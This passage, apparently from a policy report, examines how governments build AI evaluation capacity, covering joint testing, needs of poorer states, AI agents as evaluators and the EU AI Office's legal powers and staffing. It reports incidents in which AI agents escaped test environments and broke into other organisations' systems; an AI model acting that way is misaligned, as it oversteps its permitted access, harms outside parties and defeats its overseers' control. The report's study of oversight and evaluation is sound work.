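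Singapore's funding is also hard to compare with Britain's. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page says that the university centre hosting its technical work has a $50 million grant. The grant began in October 2022, before the network existed, and also covers other research, such as ways to share data safely. OpenAI has committed more than S$300 million to Singapore's AI industry, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*. The agreement covers using AI and training people to build with it. It could make the government slower to publish bad news about OpenAI's models, although there is no evidence that this has happened.

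### Scoring governments by their documents

The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries in its 2026 report on frontier AI governance, using public information up to the end of August. For each country, researchers answered yes-or-no questions about specific facts and then graded it on 22 indicators, from S (the highest) to D. For the red-teaming and audit indicator, for example, they checked whether the country had published red-team results for named models, tests of whole systems or agents, official guidance, and rules on assessing models before deployment.

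Countries graded S or A count as having "relatively stable arrangements". Eleven of the 24 countries reached that standard for safety research and risk modelling, but only five did for controlling how AI is deployed. The World Internet Conference does not combine the grades into a national score or ranking. That is sensible because a country may have good laws but nobody who can test a model.

Taking part in a joint evaluation counts as evidence under three of the 22 indicators, whatever the country did. Kenya would get the same "yes" for writing fraud tasks as another state would for correcting a translation. A "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence, which puts governments that publish little at a disadvantage. Only three of the 24 countries were lower-middle- or low-income, too few to support conclusions about poorer states in general.

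The four levels are also limited, because they describe the hardest work a state has done but not whether it can repeat that work next year.

### Does joint testing pass on skill?

South Korea is the best evidence that joint testing helps states learn to evaluate AI. In the language test, its staff marked answers from models that Singapore had run. In the agent test, they also ran their own experiments on model size and settings. By June 2026 they had designed half of a new test and built a complete set-up to run it. Singapore was somewhat more experienced than South Korea in running joint tests, and according to research on absorptive capacity, partnerships should work best with roughly this gap. But South Korea also has strong universities and technology companies, so it might have progressed as quickly without the network.

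Some of the same people also took part in successive tests. The 2026 study's four South Korean authors had all contributed to both 2025 tests. Kenya's four representatives seem to have been the same both times too. Such small teams are vulnerable to departures. Kenya would lose a quarter of its experienced group if one person took another job.

The participants learned from their mistakes. In the language test, reviewers could see the automated grader's verdict while they marked, which might have influenced them. For the agent test, Singapore kept the verdicts on a separate sheet. It also used two graders instead of one and asked reviewers to record invented facts and inconsistencies as well as passes and failures.

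Most of this learning seems to have come from shared software, written instructions and discussions between institutes. Longer placements might pass on more, as they did with Checkhov's sapphire measurements. AISI's 2026 agreements with Australia and Germany could be used to arrange them. Singapore also runs workshops for its neighbours, and people from 14 countries took part in the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026, where they tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages. Such a challenge is a good way to find talented people and faults in the applications, but it is probably too short to train an evaluator.

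Nobody seems to have measured how much skill institutes gain from any of these activities. Doing so would take few resources. Each institute could mark the same 20 difficult transcripts without help before and after a joint test, and the network could check whether the institutes' marks had moved closer to those of experienced evaluators.

### What poorer states need

Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, draws on interviews with 20 people who check AI systems in Asia, Africa and Latin America. They described shortages of time, money, skills and computing power. Access to closed models can cost thousands of dollars, and Dias cites a study that found that 75% of the world's AI chip clusters are in the United States. Some governments also fear a diplomatic backlash if they examine foreign companies too closely.

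Dias recommends that each country first decide which risks matter most to it. AI-enabled scams are a major concern in Southeast Asia, while Pacific island states worry about the environment and about who controls data in indigenous languages. African governments may care more about whether a model works well enough to justify its price. An importing state that copied AISI's priorities could test hacking ability very well without learning whether a health chatbot gives safe advice in Hausa.

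The other recommendations are to choose suitable methods, invest in skills and equipment, set clear criteria and cooperate with other countries. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises similar advice that France's institute has published for evaluators with limited resources. The institute advises them to ask first what decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then run a small test to see whether a larger one is worthwhile. This advice would help a poor state more than a long list of benchmarks would.

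Adapting a test takes a lot of work. To make the American bias test usable in India, evaluators checked its questions by hand, added and removed some, and had people verify that the rest made sense locally. Before testing any models, they also translated the test into seven languages, checked the translations and designed new ways of scoring it.

### An African institute

Some researchers have proposed a regional institute for Africa, where Kenya is the network's only member. Governments would save money on computing and software by sharing an institute, which could also test models in languages that no single government has the staff to cover.

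Dias says Africans speak between 1,500 and 3,000 languages, so the institute could not cover them all. But a modest institute could afford to cover 50, even with the added cost of translation and training. The 2025 agent test produced 312 transcripts per language. If two people mark every transcript and each needs ten minutes, marking would take 104 hours per language. Fifty languages would take about 5,200 hours, or roughly a year's work for three people. Finding two good reviewers for each language and keeping them available for the next test would be harder than paying for the work.

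The institute would face some of the same problems as southern Africa's joint medicines reviews, including unreliable donors and members that contribute very little. The host country might learn much more than the others, as Zimbabwe may have done. Kenya's experience would make it an obvious host, but is also a reason to give other countries some of the leading jobs. Laws also differ, so the same answer about copyright or privacy could be acceptable in one member state and illegal in another.

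Joint testing could sensibly start with three or four countries that share a language and a problem, such as mobile-money fraud in Swahili. Kenya's ten tasks could be the first part of the test.

### Can AI agents replace scarce staff?

If AI agents could write, run and grade the tests, a country's five evaluators might do the work of fifty. Agents can already write code and run experiments, so they should save a small team a lot of time setting up software, drafting translations and repeating known tests.

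AI agents can improve on human ideas when the goal is easy to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that worked as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten failures, including deception and flattery, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But they had a score to improve for each failure, while an evaluator in Nairobi often has to decide what to measure.

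Agents have done worse at that kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of safety research proposals that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 69%. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, so the poor results were not simply due to outdated models.

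Agents may be better at designing a fraud test than at choosing between research proposals, but the joint tests give similar reasons for caution. In the study by Singapore and South Korea, a model also played the user. In early trials it sometimes invented facts or began behaving like the assistant. Someone had to read the transcripts to notice this, and the institutes had to give the model more background to keep it in its role.

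The NAAIMES guide adds that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score, even if that is not what they wanted to know. Singapore and South Korea had people check the grader's work in 10% of their runs, or about 72. If the grader made a particular mistake in 5% of runs, a random sample of 72 would have only about a 2.5% chance (0.95⁷²) of containing no example of it. If the mistake occurred in 1% of runs, that chance would be 48%. A small team can therefore catch a grader's common mistakes by checking relatively few runs, but it could easily miss a rare one, such as a failure to notice a serious leak.

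For now, agents seem likely to help most in states where a few people can already tell a good test from a bad one. South Korea, for example, could use them to run many more tests. A state with no evaluators could use them to produce a professional-looking report, but nobody there could judge whether the report was right.

The network could test how much of the local work AI agents can do by having them write ten Kenyan fraud tasks, mixing these with the ten that Kenya's team wrote, and asking Kenyan fraud investigators to judge which ones resemble real crimes.

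## The European Union's AI Office: legal powers and hired evaluators

The European Union has given itself a legal right to demand access to a developer's models, while most other members of the joint-testing network can only ask for it. The Union has AI developers of its own, such as Mistral in France, but its 27 member states import most of their frontier AI from the United States. Its AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which include all frontier models. The European Commission, the Union's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office, launched in 2024.

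### What the Commission can demand

The Commission can start by asking a developer for documents, such as technical descriptions of a model and reports on its risks. A developer that does not answer or gives misleading information risks a fine (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

The AI Office can test a model if the documents do not show whether the developer is obeying the law, or to investigate a "systemic" risk, meaning one that could cause serious harm across the Union. *Article 92* of the law, as published online by the European Commission, requires the Office to consult a board of member states first and allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to do the testing. A panel of 60 independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the Office a formal alert.

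The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including its source code, its weights and the machines that host it. The developer must remove technical limits that would seriously hinder the test. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did, whereas AISI can only request this.

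If the Commission finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it. In an urgent case it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has initial evidence of a breach. The largest fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher.

However, a developer can sell a new model in Europe before the AI Office has looked at it, because the Act does not create a licensing system like those for reactors and medicines.

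| Date | What took effect |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The AI Act itself |
| August 2025 | Developers' duties for new general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines |
| 10 August 2026 | The detailed rules on access and outside experts |

The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change when the powers over general-purpose models began. It also gave the AI Office the job of supervising AI products whose maker built the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes.

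For a year, then, developers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from the scientific panel during that time. But the Commission did not announce the panel's members until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so for ten of the twelve months there was no panel to send alerts.

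### Five months of talks about Mythos

AISI had already tested Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April 2026, but the European Union had to negotiate for access. Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the American order of June cut ENISA off, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, could still use the preview version.

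On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA had access to Mythos 5. By then, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), selected partners had been using the model for three months. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the talks took five months. At the time of the announcement, ENISA was starting to test Mythos 5, and Anthropic had launched its successor, Mythos 5.1, nine days earlier.

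It is unclear whether the law helped. The Commission had been able to demand access since 2 August, and Anthropic may have preferred to agree before being ordered to. But the talks had begun in April, and the June order had interrupted them for reasons unrelated to European law. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and the Commission presented ENISA's access as the result of negotiation. BDM adds that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after OpenAI published the model's system card. Some of the delay with Mythos was therefore probably specific to Anthropic or to Washington's treatment of its models.

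### Letters to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions.

Another set of requests concerned the summer's incidents, in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Both companies then replied to questions that the documents had not settled, which is the best evidence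 so far that the law adds something to voluntary cooperation.

The replies have not yet led to a decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but some lawyers doubt the Act reaches that far. If those lawyers are right, the Commission's powers are strong over models on sale but much weaker over models still in the laboratory, where these incidents began.

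As of early December there was no public sign that the AI Office had tested any model under the Act. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies. This is partly because the law requires the Office to request documents before it tests a model for compliance. The Office can skip that step when it investigates a systemic risk, and agents that break into other companies' systems would seem to be a good reason to investigate one.

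Outside the Act, the Union ran hacking tests in the 2025 joint exercise, which is level 2 work. Its legal powers would allow level 4 work, but it has not yet shown publicly that it can do work at that level.

### Seventy-two people

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance, and 38 worked in the AI safety unit, which would run or judge evaluations. Earlier that year Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The two figures may count people differently, but the unit does not seem to have grown as its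 new powers approached.

Hiring has been slow. In late 2024, the Commission advertised for a lead scientific adviser to oversee model testing, and Euronews (2025) reported that the post was still empty the following May. The Commission found nobody suitable within the EU's institutions. In summer 2026, it announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, gives several reasons for the office's difficulty in hiring. Recent adverts offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year. Because EU staff pay little tax, these salaries are good by most standards, but AI companies offer far more. Applications took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Recruits had to be EU citizens, and there was informal pressure to balance nationalities across the 27 member states.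 Many of the best European researchers had moved to the United States or preferred London or Paris to Brussels.

| | AI Office | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff in mid-2026 | 145 | about 200 |
| Staff closest to evaluation | 38 in the safety unit | over 100 technical staff |
| Early budget | €46.5 million | £100 million |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | almost any nationality, for many technical jobs |
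| Legal right to test a model | Yes | No |

The Office has attracted some good people all the same. The first member of its safety unit, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and others came from Google and AISI. But Transformer found from public LinkedIn profiles that at least two people had left the Office for AISI in 2025. That is under 2% of the staff, but the figure covers only moves to AISI that people made public.

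The Commission plans to recruit about 40 more people for the two units during 2027, if the budget allows. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) warns that the recruitment may be postponed or cancelled. If the Commission fills all 40 posts and 15% of the present 72 staff leave during the year, the two units will have about 101 people. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, and Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called for 200. If new recruits need two years to become competent, as in the earlier staffing example, those who join in mid-2027 will not be competent until mid-2029.

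A small team can still do a lot with deep access, as METR's lone evaluator did at Anthropic. If the AI Office sent three excellent people to work inside a developer, they might learn more than 30 people using the public interface. The Office would have to focus on a few developers and a few risks, as Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI recommended to Soares.

### Hired evaluators

The Commission has also tried to buy the expertise it lacks. In 2025 it invited bids for €9.08 million of evaluation work. It split the work into six contracts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; hacking; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and wider harms to society. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* puts the hacking contract at €2 million and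 the CBRN and loss-of-control contracts at €1.8 million each, leaving about €3.5 million for the other three.

The AI Office contracted outside evaluators faster than it hired staff, but the process was still slow. Bids were due on 25 August 2025, and winners were announcing their contracts by February 2026. FAR.AI, an American research group, leads the team for CBRN risks. It will supply descriptions of likely threats, tests based on them and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The consultancy Technopolis is working on the contract for harms to society, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026).

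These contracts are small. At least six organisations share the €1.8 million for CBRN, or about €300,000 each if they divide it equally. At €150,000 per person per year, each share would pay for two people for one year. All six contracts together are worth less than two months of AISI's spending.

The tender notice, reposted as the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, required new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". This requirement should stop developers from training their models on the tasks, and it suggests the Commission will keep the tools when the contracts end. The know-how is harder to keep, because a contractor's staff will remember which tasks they discarded and why a model failed, and will take that knowledge to their next client. The tools will also need regular updates as models improve.

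The notice does give the Office a way to learn, since the contractors must hold workshops with its staff to work out how each kind of harm might happen and what level of risk would be cause for concern. The staff should learn more from doing this with biologists than from reading the finished report. A few months after the contract ends, the Commission could check how much they had learned by having them test a new model with the contractors' tools but without the contractors' help.

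The Office also needs staff who can recognise poor work. The UAE's nuclear regulator could rely on consultants because its senior staff had spent years judging reactors elsewhere. The AI Office is strongest in cybersecurity, so it can probably judge contractors who test hacking better than those who test biology. As an inexpensive check, its staff could mark a sample of answers before seeing the contractor's marks. If the two sets of marks often differed, the Office could pay an independent specialist to find out why.

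Few evaluators have both experience and complete independence. SecureBio (2026), a member of the FAR.AI team, also works for CAISI, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it. When the Commission appoints an expert to test a model under the Act, its rules require it to consider any contract the expert has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. The rules do not forbid appointing an expert who has had such a contract, which seems right, because a strict ban would exclude many of the people who know how to test unreleased models. But the developer may object to the choice of expert, and an evaluator that wants more work from OpenAI has a reason to be lenient.

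Two of the evaluators the Union has hired, FAR.AI and SecureBio, are American organizations, and the United States also exports the models. A future American order could in principle restrict their work for the Union. This is speculative, but an importing state that contracts out its testing should check which other governments have authority over its contractors.

### Will developers stay in the European market?

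One objection to the Union's approach is that developers may release their models late in Europe or not at all. The size of the market makes a complete withdrawal unlikely. Suppose a developer has worldwide sales of €50 billion a year, including €8 billion in the Union. The largest fine would be €1.5 billion, whereas leaving would cost the developer €8 billion every year. It would rather pay the fine than leave, and would probably hand over the model to avoid the fine.

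A small importing state could not make the same threat. If it copied the law but bought only €500 million of AI a year from this developer, the largest fine would be three times the developer's annual sales there, and leaving would be cheaper than paying it. Small states would need to act together or rely on the terms of their government contracts.

Delay is a more realistic worry. A developer may launch in Europe a few weeks late while its lawyers finish the paperwork, and European hospitals and banks would wait longer for a model that could help them find flaws in their software. The powers are four months old, so it is too soon to know how common such delays will be. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, so they evidently expect to keep selling in Europe. Meta has not signed and can expect more questions from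 the Commission as a result.

Opposition from Washington could do more to weaken the law. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said the EU would pay "a very big price". The Commission may hesitate to fine an American AI developer if it expects tariffs in return. An export order like the one in June would be a harder problem, because the Commission could demand a model that American law forbade Anthropic to supply. Anthropic would almost certainly obey its own government, and fining it would not give the AI Office a model to test.
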